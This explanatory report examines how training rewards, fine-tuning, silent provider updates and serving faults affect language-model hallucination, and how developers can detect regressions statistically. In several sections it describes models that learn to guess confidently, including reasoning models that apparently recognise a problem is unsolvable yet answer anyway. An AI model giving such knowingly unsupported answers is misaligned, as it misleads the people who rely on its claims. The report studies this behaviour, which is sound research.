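Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) added an experiment to the *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They tested four leading models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This reduced wrong answers for all four models, but it also reduced right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method.

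The team then stated the scoring rule in the prompt, and the models abstained more when the threshold was higher. Checking for agreement now improved the score at every penalty, including zero, where the model instead chose the better of its two answers. But Kalai and colleagues found that without that check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question.

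The experiment shows the incentive clearly, but it is weaker evidence about what developers do, since it does not show that any company released a model because the model guessed more.

### More errors with the same knowledge

An update can increase a model's errors without removing any knowledge if it lowers the confidence threshold for answering. Suppose that on a test of 100 questions, the model's confidence in its answer is 90% for 30 questions, 60% for another 30 and 20% for the remaining 40, and its answers are correct at those rates. The table shows the expected results at three thresholds.

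| Model answers if confidence is above | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 27 | 3 | 70 | 27 | 18 |
| 50% | 45 | 15 | 40 | 45 | 0 |
| 0% | 53 | 47 | 0 | 53 | −88 |

If an update lowers the threshold from 75% to 0%, accuracy rises from 27% to 53%, but the number of wrong answers also rises, from 3 to 47.

Partial knowledge of many subjects can also make it harder for a model to judge when to abstain. In the post accompanying their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can abstain, but a model with some knowledge has to judge whether it has enough to answer. Small models don't always abstain when they should, though. For example, gpt-5-thinking-nano guessed wrong on many SimpleQA questions.

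### Reinforcement learning on final answers

Many developers now use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer against the solution, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, an occasional lucky guess is enough for training to favour guessing over "I don't know". Right-or-wrong grading creates the same incentive, but here the incentive directly changes the model's weights.

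In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the effect on four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 40,000 competition maths problems, instructing it to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. They then tested it on questions with no answer: 600 maths word problems, 1,032 factual questions and 246 altered competition problems.

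In one altered problem, someone erases one number from a run of consecutive whole numbers. The solver must find the erased number from the average of the rest, without being told where the run starts. A model trained in the usual way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Refusal rates fell for all four models on all three tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The researchers then repeated the training, but replaced 10% of the original problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for declining them. The table compares refusal rates after the two kinds of training.

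| Model | Word problems, usual training | Word problems, 10% unanswerable | Factual questions, usual training | Factual questions, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |

This is good evidence that the reward made the models abstain less, because the same reinforcement learning with a slightly different mix of problems had almost the opposite result in three of the four models. The smallest model learned to decline reliably only when at least 30% of the problems were unanswerable.

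The results on factual questions are less convincing. Shi and colleagues trained on maths alone and found a refusal rate of 99% on unanswerable factual questions, which could mean that the learning carried over to another subject. But they tested answerable questions only in maths, and a model that declined every factual question, including easy ones, would score 100% on the unanswerable ones.

Larger comparisons have found similar results. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer, such as those with false premises or missing information. Training for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average, even in maths and science, and larger models did little better than small ones. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares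 reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models and also attributes the weaker abstention to reasoning training. Its reasoning models wrote at least as much before answering unanswerable questions as answerable ones, and the extra text did not lead them to abstain.

Some of these models may recognise that a problem is unsolvable and answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't. If so, training has had more effect on when the models answer than on what they can recognise.

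Rewarding a model's reasoning as well as its answer may reduce false claims. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *FaithRL* that rewarding only the outcome encourages overconfidence because it ignores how the model reached its answer. Their method penalises unsupported steps and gives credit for valid ones even when the final answer is wrong. It lowered hallucination rates across several models while maintaining, and often improving, the share of correct answers. So reinforcement learning does not have to make models less truthful, and much depends on what it rewards.

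### What may have happened with o3

OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its o-series models to reason. After the release of o3, Neil Chowdhury of Transluce, an AI research lab, offered TechCrunch (2025) the hypothesis that this type of training may amplify problems that ordinary post-training reduces without fully removing. The experiments on open models make this plausible, but testing it properly would require versions of o3 trained with and without the suspected rewards.

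OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims than o1, both true and false. This describes what changed but not why, and it is compatible with Chowdhury's explanation. A model with exactly o1's knowledge would match o3's PersonQA totals if it guessed on 29 more questions per hundred, with a 41% chance of being right on each. The totals aren't enough to show that this happened, because o3 may also have learned some facts and lost others.

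Results from later models suggest that reasoning training does not always lead to more hallucinations. Like o4-mini, gpt-5-thinking-mini reasons before answering, but it abstained far more often on SimpleQA.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. If those examples contain facts the model could not already recall, learning them can damage its recall of others. This is a loss of usable knowledge, unlike a lower threshold for answering.

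In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested this mainly on Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They sorted simple facts, such as the capital of a country, into known facts, which the model got right under every version of the prompt, and unknown facts, which it got right under none. They then fine-tuned it on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on other facts it had known before fine-tuning. For comparison, they also trained it on known facts only.

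| Training | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | none included | 96% |
| Known and unknown facts | 95% | 78% |
| Known and unknown facts, changing only the attention layers | 1% | 93% |

In the mixed training, accuracy on the other known facts first rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training contained only known facts, which is strong evidence that the new facts caused the decline. Changing only the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate words to each other, prevented most of this decline, but the model then learned almost none of the new facts.

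When a model learns new facts, it can forget old ones, and interference between similar names explains this forgetting better than a general habit of answering whether the model knows or not. To test for such a habit, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model invented facts about things with either realistic names or random codes. After learning that an invented city called "Bergadena" was in Greece, the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. With random codes, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. The experiment does not rule out a general habit of answering, which would show up mainly on questions the model had never been able to answer.

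The damage is also avoidable. When the researchers penalised the model for drifting from the answers of an earlier copy of itself, accuracy on known facts fell by only about two points, and the model learned the new facts nearly as well as without the penalty. In a more realistic test, with 15,000 examples from a public set of instructions and answers, ordinary fine-tuning lowered factual accuracy by 7.4 points from its peak but left it only 2.6 points below where it started. The drop in the first experiment was much larger, so it may overstate the effect of a typical update. All the models in the study were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model.

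### Distillation and preference training

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one to make a cheaper version. The small model can store fewer facts, and it may learn to imitate the larger model's confident answers even on subjects the small model knows little about. Smaller models tend to hallucinate more. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Qwen3-4B had a higher hallucination rate than Qwen3-8B before any further training. That comparison shows an effect of size, but it can't show whether copying a larger model adds to it.

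The case against distillation, or training a model to imitate a larger one's answers, is mostly indirect. Those answers will often contain facts that the smaller model doesn't know, so distillation could cause the kind of forgetting that Kaplan and colleagues measured. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* includes a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones can't separate the effect of distillation from that of learning to reason. A more direct test would train two copies of a small model, one on a larger model's answers and the other on the same answers with any facts the small model didn't already know removed.

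Preference training rewards a model for answers that people, or a judge standing in for them, like better. Evaluators who are impressed by length or confidence may reward false claims they haven't checked. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* tested several rewards on the same Qwen3 models. Training for a high rating from a general-purpose judge increased hallucination in long answers, to 65.4% on the paper's measure. An all-or-nothing reward for factual accuracy, which checked answers against retrieved documents, produced the largest reduction of any method tested.

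This is good evidence that the choice of reward matters, but the general judge rated overall quality, so the result does not show that a preference for longer or more confident answers was responsible. Preference training can also reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it did, including hallucinations about conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

### The cost of training a model to abstain

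Developers can lower a model's error rate by rewarding abstention, but the model then usually gives fewer correct answers. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 90% to 85% on a school maths test and from 57% to 50% on 40 competition problems. Replacing half of them reduced average accuracy on answerable problems from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

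Flaws in the unanswerable problems may explain some of this. The researchers had another model, o3-mini, write them by altering solvable ones, and about 13% of the alterations they checked by hand were faulty. Some training examples therefore probably rewarded the model for declining problems it could have solved.

The size of the reward for abstaining also matters. *TruthRL* (2025) compares rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The negative reward increased hallucination and the positive one made the model abstain too often, so 0 worked best. A reward of 0 can discourage guessing only if wrong answers score below 0. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that moderate rewards can substantially reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

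How much accuracy a developer has to give up depends on which guesses the model stops making. In the example of 100 questions above, the developer of a model that answers everything could raise its threshold to 50%, which would avoid 32 wrong answers and lose 8 right ones. Raising the threshold again, to 75%, would avoid only 12 more wrong answers and lose 18 more right ones. The second increase is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good.

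gpt-5-thinking-mini gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini and only slightly fewer right ones. This looks like the first step in reducing a model's errors. A developer can expect a similar result when the old model guesses at almost everything and most of its guesses are wrong. If a model already abstains when it has little idea of the answer, reducing errors further will probably mean losing more right answers, unless the model also learns more facts or gets better at telling which of its answers are right.

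## How does a deployed model change without notice?

A provider can update a model, and so change how often it gives false answers, without renaming the product. Chat users see almost nothing of these updates. Developers who use the model through an API, which lets their programs send it requests, see somewhat more. They can often pin a snapshot, which means requesting a fixed version of the model by name, but only until the provider retires it.

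### What users and developers can see

| What changes | What a chat user can see | What a developer on the API can see |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot behind an alias | A product name such as "GPT-5" | Versioned model names, but seldom a list of what each alias currently points to |
| System prompt | Nothing, unless the provider publishes it | The developer's own prompt, but not any text the provider adds |
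| Routing | Usually not which model answered | No record of the route in the response |
| Retrieval index | The pages cited, but not what the index gained or lost | The same, unless the developer runs the search |
| Numerical precision | Nothing | Usually nothing |
| Serving software | Nothing, unless the provider reports a fault | Nothing, unless the provider reports a fault |

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine companies disclose about the models they sell through their own APIs. All nine offer versioned names, but only five document a name that a developer can pin to a fixed snapshot, and only two publish a central list of the snapshots behind their aliases. Seven of the companies also run a chatbot, and none of them discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

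The companies disclose that the model behind an alias can change. Abraham and Bucknall quote Anthropic's documentation, which says that its aliases "update over time", and Google's, which says that an auto-updated Gemini alias always points to the latest stable model. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in 19 months. The form of a name doesn't reliably show whether the model behind it can change. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic has used names without dates for fixed snapshots, so developers have to check the documentation.

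Chat products and APIs can also differ in their system prompts, safety filters and retrieval, so a developer who tests a model through the API may not be testing what chat users get. On the HalluHard benchmark, web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate, which suggests that a worse search index could do as much harm as a worse model.

Providers can save money through quantization, which means storing a model's weights with fewer digits of precision. Of seven companies that host other developers' models, only Together AI states the precision it uses for each model. It lists a four-bit format for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, while Groq serves the same weights without stating a precision.

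These gaps make published hallucination rates harder to use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking", but the API uses names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the results. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one in the published evaluation. For their study, one person did the scoring from public documents, and a co-author then audited the evidence. The study measures what companies disclose, so it can't show how often they make changes without saying so.

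### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was the first well-known measurement of a change between versions. It compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on several tasks, including whether a number such as 17077 is prime. In the first reported results for the prime-number task, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The test used 500 different numbers, although a *Fortune* article, *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple...* (Confino, 2023), described the figures as the results of asking about 17077 repeatedly.

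All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor repeated the test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 showed the reverse pattern. Even when a model listed the divisors to check, it usually answered without doing the divisions. A model can be capable of a task and still not do it in response to a particular prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the models' behaviour had changed, but that nothing in the original paper showed a loss of capability.

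Chen and colleagues' revised paper adds 500 composite numbers to the test. With these included, GPT-4's accuracy falls from 84.0% to 51.1% between March and June, while GPT-3.5's rises from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite, which fits the objection well. But the March version's 84% is far better than guessing, which conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that all the models were equally bad.

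The choice of composite numbers probably explains much of this disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues sampled from composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even, and the March GPT-4 could recognise easy cases like these. It also followed the instruction to work step by step, and scored only 59.6% without that instruction. The June version ignored the instruction, and the average response shrank from 638 characters to four. Most of the fall in accuracy seems to come from the June version not working through the problem. The experiment can't show whether a different prompt would have restored the March accuracy.

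The coding results show a change in behaviour even more clearly. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% in March. The code had improved, but a product that passed GPT-4's output straight into another program would have stopped working. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of capability.

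None of these tasks measures a hallucination rate. The closest is a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4% while 12.2% of its answers changed, so the June version corrected some earlier errors and introduced others. The study compares two publicly dated snapshots. A developer who had pinned the March snapshot would have kept its behaviour for the time being, but an alias can move to a newer snapshot without any action by the developer.

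### Faults in the servers that ran Claude

In August and September 2025, some users of Anthropic's models got worse answers even though the company had not released new weights for those models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three overlapping faults in how the company ran the models.

The first fault was in routing. From 5 August, Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, about 0.8% at first, to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding product, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some users were affected much more than others, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. On Amazon's cloud,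 misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

On 25 August, Anthropic also misconfigured some servers that used Google's TPU chips. These servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens (the pieces of text a model writes) that made no sense in context. A few people who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

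The remaining fault involved numerical precision. The servers chose each token from the most probable candidates, but different parts of the calculation used 16-bit and 32-bit numbers and could rank different tokens first. As a result, the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had worked around one form of this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the top tokens. For certain models and batch sizes, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and some of Sonnet 4's traffic.

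Anthropic doesn't report whether false statements became more common, but the precision fault could plausibly have caused some. If a model is writing someone's birth year and the most probable digit disappears, it will write a different year. Pinning a snapshot would not have helped, because the faults were in the servers, not the weights.

Anthropic's tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the results were noisy. The small share of affected traffic would also have made detection harder. If misrouting lowered accuracy on affected requests by 20 points, for example, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower overall accuracy by only 0.16 points, which few tests could distinguish from chance. At the 16% peak, the drop would be 3.2 points. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Symptoms differed between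 platforms, so users' complaints did not reveal a single cause.

Anthropic did not announce on its status page that it had identified the root causes until 12 September, more than five weeks after the misrouting began (*Model output quality*, 2025). It has since promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the systems that serve customers. The company also says that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, a claim outsiders cannot check directly.

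### Claude Code in 2026

A similar episode followed in spring 2026, this time involving the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes.

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to make it respond faster. It reversed the change on 7 April after users complained.
- On 26 March, it introduced a feature that was meant to clear old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after an hour's break. A bug made it clear the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
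- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. It removed the line on 20 April because coding quality had suffered.

Anthropic tested the new prompt internally for several weeks and found no problem. It later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. InfoQ (2026) notes that staff were also using different builds of Claude Code from the public, and that the reasoning bug appeared only in stale sessions.

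According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo, an outsider, analysed 6,852 of her own Claude Code session files and found that the model had begun to edit code before researching it and was reasoning less deeply. Anthropic's account describes similar symptoms but doesn't confirm everything in her analysis. Users had some notice, because a message in the product explained the lower reasoning setting.

None of these changes affected the API, so someone monitoring Opus 4.6 there would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code users were getting worse results. The case shows how a product can get worse even when the model's weights don't change. The problems were mainly with coding, and Anthropic gives no figures for false claims, so the case is not evidence that hallucinations increased.

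### How an outsider can detect a change

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so comparing one answer from each date is not enough to show that the model has changed. When Chen and colleagues gave an opinion survey to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, 27% of the answers differed. But running the same version twice also changed 2.8% of the answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. To detect an update, a test has to find more change than this ordinary variation.

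#### Comparing samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a two-sample test. The tester sends the same prompts many times on each date and asks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model. One version measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then calculates

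difference = (average similarity within the old set) + (average similarity within the new set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

If the model hasn't changed, answers should be about as similar between the sets as within them, and the result should be close to zero. To see how large a difference chance could produce, the tester pools the answers, shuffles them into two random groups and repeats the calculation many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a difference as large as the one between the original sets, the tester concludes that the model has changed.

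This test often misses changes. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried it on smaller models they had quantized. It detected the change less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5% of the time, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. It also did little better than chance when a fifth of the samples came from a substitute model. It would therefore have been a poor way to detect Anthropic's misrouting, which affected at most 16% of requests and did not involve a different model. Differences in serving software can also make two copies of the same model look different.

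#### Tracking token probabilities

Some APIs return the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens as well as the token the model chose. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the logarithms of these probabilities. They repeat the request on each date and average the values for each token. Their measure of change is

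*S* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

where *n* is the number of tokens observed, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token *i* on the two dates. For example, if one token moves from −0.5 to −0.7 and another from −2.0 to −1.6, *S* is (0.2 + 0.4)/2, or 0.3. The averages matter because the probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, depending on what other requests the server is handling. As in the two-sample test, reshuffling the measurements shows how large a difference chance could produce.

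Chauvin and colleagues compared methods on 290 altered versions of five small open models. Some alterations were tiny, such as a single step of further training. The table gives each method's AUC, which is the probability that it scores a changed model as more different from the original than an unchanged copy; guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
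| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Two-sample test on answers | 0.670 | $146 |

Tracking token probabilities puts the pair in the wrong order about one time in 12, compared with one in three for the two-sample test. Its lead over the algebra questions could be due to chance, since the margins of error overlap, but it costs far less. The researchers who invented the method ran the comparison, and the alternatives would probably do better in a test with larger changes.

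The team also monitored 189 API endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and none involved OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The false-alarm rate is therefore unknown, although the researchers set a strict threshold to keep it low.

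Many providers don't return token probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many providers, returned them. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes finding prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two next tokens, so that a slight change in the model visibly shifts its answers. This method needs only the model's output and costs about a thirtieth as much as the next-best output-only method. Contracts can also hinder testing. Six of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample have terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it.

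#### What a detected change means for factuality

These methods are designed to detect any change, whether it makes a model's answers more truthful, less truthful or neither. One of Chauvin and colleagues' 37 detections was probably a superficial change to how a provider converted tokens into text, because the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. A provider that trained its model to answer "I don't know" more often would also trigger an alarm, even though its users would get fewer false answers.

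Factuality can decline without triggering a change detector. For example, the prompt "x" will not reveal that a search index has lost its medical pages. Change detection is most useful as a cheap way to decide when to test the model on factual questions. Those tests can show whether its hallucination rate has risen.

### Retirement and the limits of pinning

A developer can avoid a moving alias by pinning a snapshot, but the provider will eventually withdraw the snapshot. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) lists retirement dates compiled from providers' pages in July 2026. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 in October 2025, 16 months after its release, and OpenAI planned to retire the original GPT-5 in December 2026, also after 16 months. Of 8,931 mentions of models in biomedical papers, 42% referred to a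 model that had already been retired at publication or was due to retire within two years.

Models can disappear within weeks of being tested. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested models through a single commercial host between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the host had withdrawn ten of the 15 models named in the paper, including four of the eight the study ranked, in two batches on 16 June and 15 July. These figures cover one host of open models, not the whole industry. Someone with enough hardware could run downloaded copies of the weights, but customers who relied on the host had to switch to another model or host.

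Many teams switch long before they have to. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* cites an estimate that a model's use has a half-life of about six weeks. The estimate comes from Vercel, which runs a gateway between developers and AI providers. It is based on Vercel's customers in 2026, who may be quicker than most to try new models. Some older models remain popular. Claude Haiku 4.5 was still among the gateway's most widely used paid models, although its successor, Haiku 5.5, was already available. The six-week figure therefore describes how quickly use shifts to newer models, not how long a developer can keep an old one.

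Moving to another host can extend access to a withdrawn model. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's service listed it until 10 September. The same weights need testing again after a move, though, because the new host may use different filters or numerical precision. Running an open-weight model on one's own machines gives much more control, because nobody else can withdraw the weights or update the software.

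For everyone else, pinning postpones the change and can make it larger. A developer who keeps one snapshot for 16 months may skip several releases and then have to accept all their differences at once. The best time to compare the old snapshot with its replacement is before the retirement date, while both are available. After that, developers have only saved answers to compare against. Sarkar could repeat much of the analysis after the models were retired only because the study's 293 raw outputs had been saved, but saved outputs can't show how a retired model would have answered a new question.

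## How is a regression detected with an evaluation suite?

To find out whether an update has raised the hallucination rate, a developer runs the same questions through the old and new versions and compares the two answers to each question. If the questions on which only the new version hallucinates clearly outnumber those on which only the old version does, the new version has regressed. Deciding what counts as a clear difference is hard because a model's answers vary from run to run and the worst errors are often rare.

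### Setting up the comparison

The questions should come from real use. The developer of a pharmacy chatbot, for instance, could randomly sample customers' questions. That sample might include only a handful about dangerous drug interactions, so the developer would write an additional set on those and report its result separately. Each question needs a reference answer or a source document, and someone has to replace questions whose answers are out of date.

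Next, the developer records everything that could affect an answer: the system prompt, the documents supplied, web access, the reasoning setting and the exact snapshot, since an alias could switch to a different snapshot during the test. These settings should match the product's. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, to get steadier answers, because this can change the score without making the product any better. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly across a set of true-or-false questions, from one in three to certainty. It scores 67% on average, but at a temperature of zero it always gives its likelier answer and scores 75%.

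Both versions then answer every question several times, ideally over the same days and in mixed order, so that a server fault affects both. The old version also gets a second full run, to show how much its answers vary without an update. A grader who can't see which version wrote an answer marks it as correct, false or an abstention. If the grader is a judge model, the same version of it has to grade every answer, because judge models can also regress when they are updated. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite graded search results better overall than version 3.1 but misgraded 5.7% of the items that 3.1 had graded correctly.

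The developer should also decide, before seeing any results, how large a rise would stop the release.

### A worked example

Suppose the suite has 1,000 questions. The old version hallucinates on 100 of them and the new version on 120, so the rate as a share of all questions rises from 10% to 12%. If each version had answered its own separate sample of questions, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a chance difference) would be

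√(0.10 × 0.90/1,000 + 0.12 × 0.88/1,000) ≈ 0.014

Dividing the two-point rise by its standard error gives *z* ≈ 1.4. This is inconclusive, because by convention a difference is statistically significant only if *z* is beyond 1.96 in either direction, which would happen by chance one time in 20 if the underlying rate had not changed.

But both versions answered the same questions, so the developer can match up their answers.

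| | New version sound | New version hallucinates |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version sound** | 850 | 50 |
| **Old version hallucinates** | 30 | 70 |

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, ignores the 920 questions on which the versions agree. If the update had no effect on the rate, the other 80 should split about evenly between newly wrong and newly right. With *b* newly wrong and *c* newly right,

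*z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*) = (50 − 30)/√80 ≈ 2.2

Chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 3% of the time, so the same totals now show a regression. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact version of the test that checks only for deterioration. The result is the probability of getting 50 or more heads in 80 coin tosses, which is just under 2%.

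Pairing helps because some questions are hard for both versions, and those errors cancel out. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, about 108 questions would be newly wrong and 88 newly right. The difference would still be 20, but *z* would be 20/√196, or 1.4, the same as for separate samples. Comparing two versions takes fewer questions when they agree more often. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired one.

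A statistically significant result gives little information about the size of the rise. In this example, the 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from about 0.25 to 3.75 percentage points, so the new version could be trivially worse or much worse.

### Measuring the noise

Suppose the old version's second run differs from its first on 40 questions, with 20 newly wrong and 20 newly right. About half of the 80 changes after the update could be ordinary variation. This variation should produce new errors and new correct answers equally often, so it doesn't bias the test, but it makes a real imbalance harder to detect. If the 40 changes between the old version's runs instead split 35 to 5, something other than the model has probably changed, such as the documents or the servers, and the developer needs to find it before comparing versions.

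Kübler and colleagues at Amazon measured this variation on a suite of 25,282 questions. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B twice with the same command at a temperature of zero, 1.31% of the scores changed. Moving the model to other hardware or serving software changed 2.4% to 2.8% of them, because tiny rounding differences can lead a model to choose a different word. None of these changes significantly lowered accuracy.

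The number of changed answers is not a reliable sign of a regression by itself. One compressed version of the model changed 8.7% of the scores with no measurable loss of accuracy, while another changed 9.0% and lost 0.79 points. The paired test flagged only the second. Kübler and colleagues say their method can detect a drop as small as 0.3 points, but that result is less certain because the drop crossed the threshold on two of their three tests. Flagging a regression whenever any one of three tests crosses the threshold raises the false-alarm rate above the usual 5%.

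Asking each question several times reduces the noise, up to a point. In Miller's analysis, the variance (the square of the standard error) of a model's average score is

(*Q* + *A*/*K*)/*n*

where *n* is the number of questions, *K* is the number of answers to each, *Q* is the variation between questions and *A* is the variation between answers to the same question. If questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, *Q* is 1/12 and *A* is 1/6. Asking twice then cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. After a few repeats, the developer would do better to add questions.

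If a model answers each of 1,000 questions five times, the 5,000 results aren't independent, so the developer has to average the scores for each question first. The developer then subtracts the old version's average from the new one's for each question and divides the mean of these differences by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √*n*, where *n* is the number of questions. This replaces McNemar's test, which needs a single yes or no for each question.

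### How many questions are enough?

Rare errors need large suites. To have an 80% chance of detecting a given rise (its "power") with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a developer needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / rise²

questions, where the variance is that of the difference on a single question. Take a rise from 2% to 3%. With separate samples, the variance is 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97, or 0.0487, and *n* comes to about 3,800 questions for each version. With only 1,000 for each, the test would miss the rise about seven times in ten.

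In a paired test, the variance is the share of questions whose answers change between right and wrong, minus the square of the rise in the error rate. If 2% of questions become wrong and 1% become right, the variance is 0.0299, and about 2,350 questions are enough to detect the rise. The developer has to guess the share that will change in advance, ideally from an earlier update.

The worked example's result was barely significant, with a *z* of 2.2. If the true rise were two points and the developer repeated the test on 1,000 new questions, the result would be significant only about 60% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would require almost 1,600 questions.

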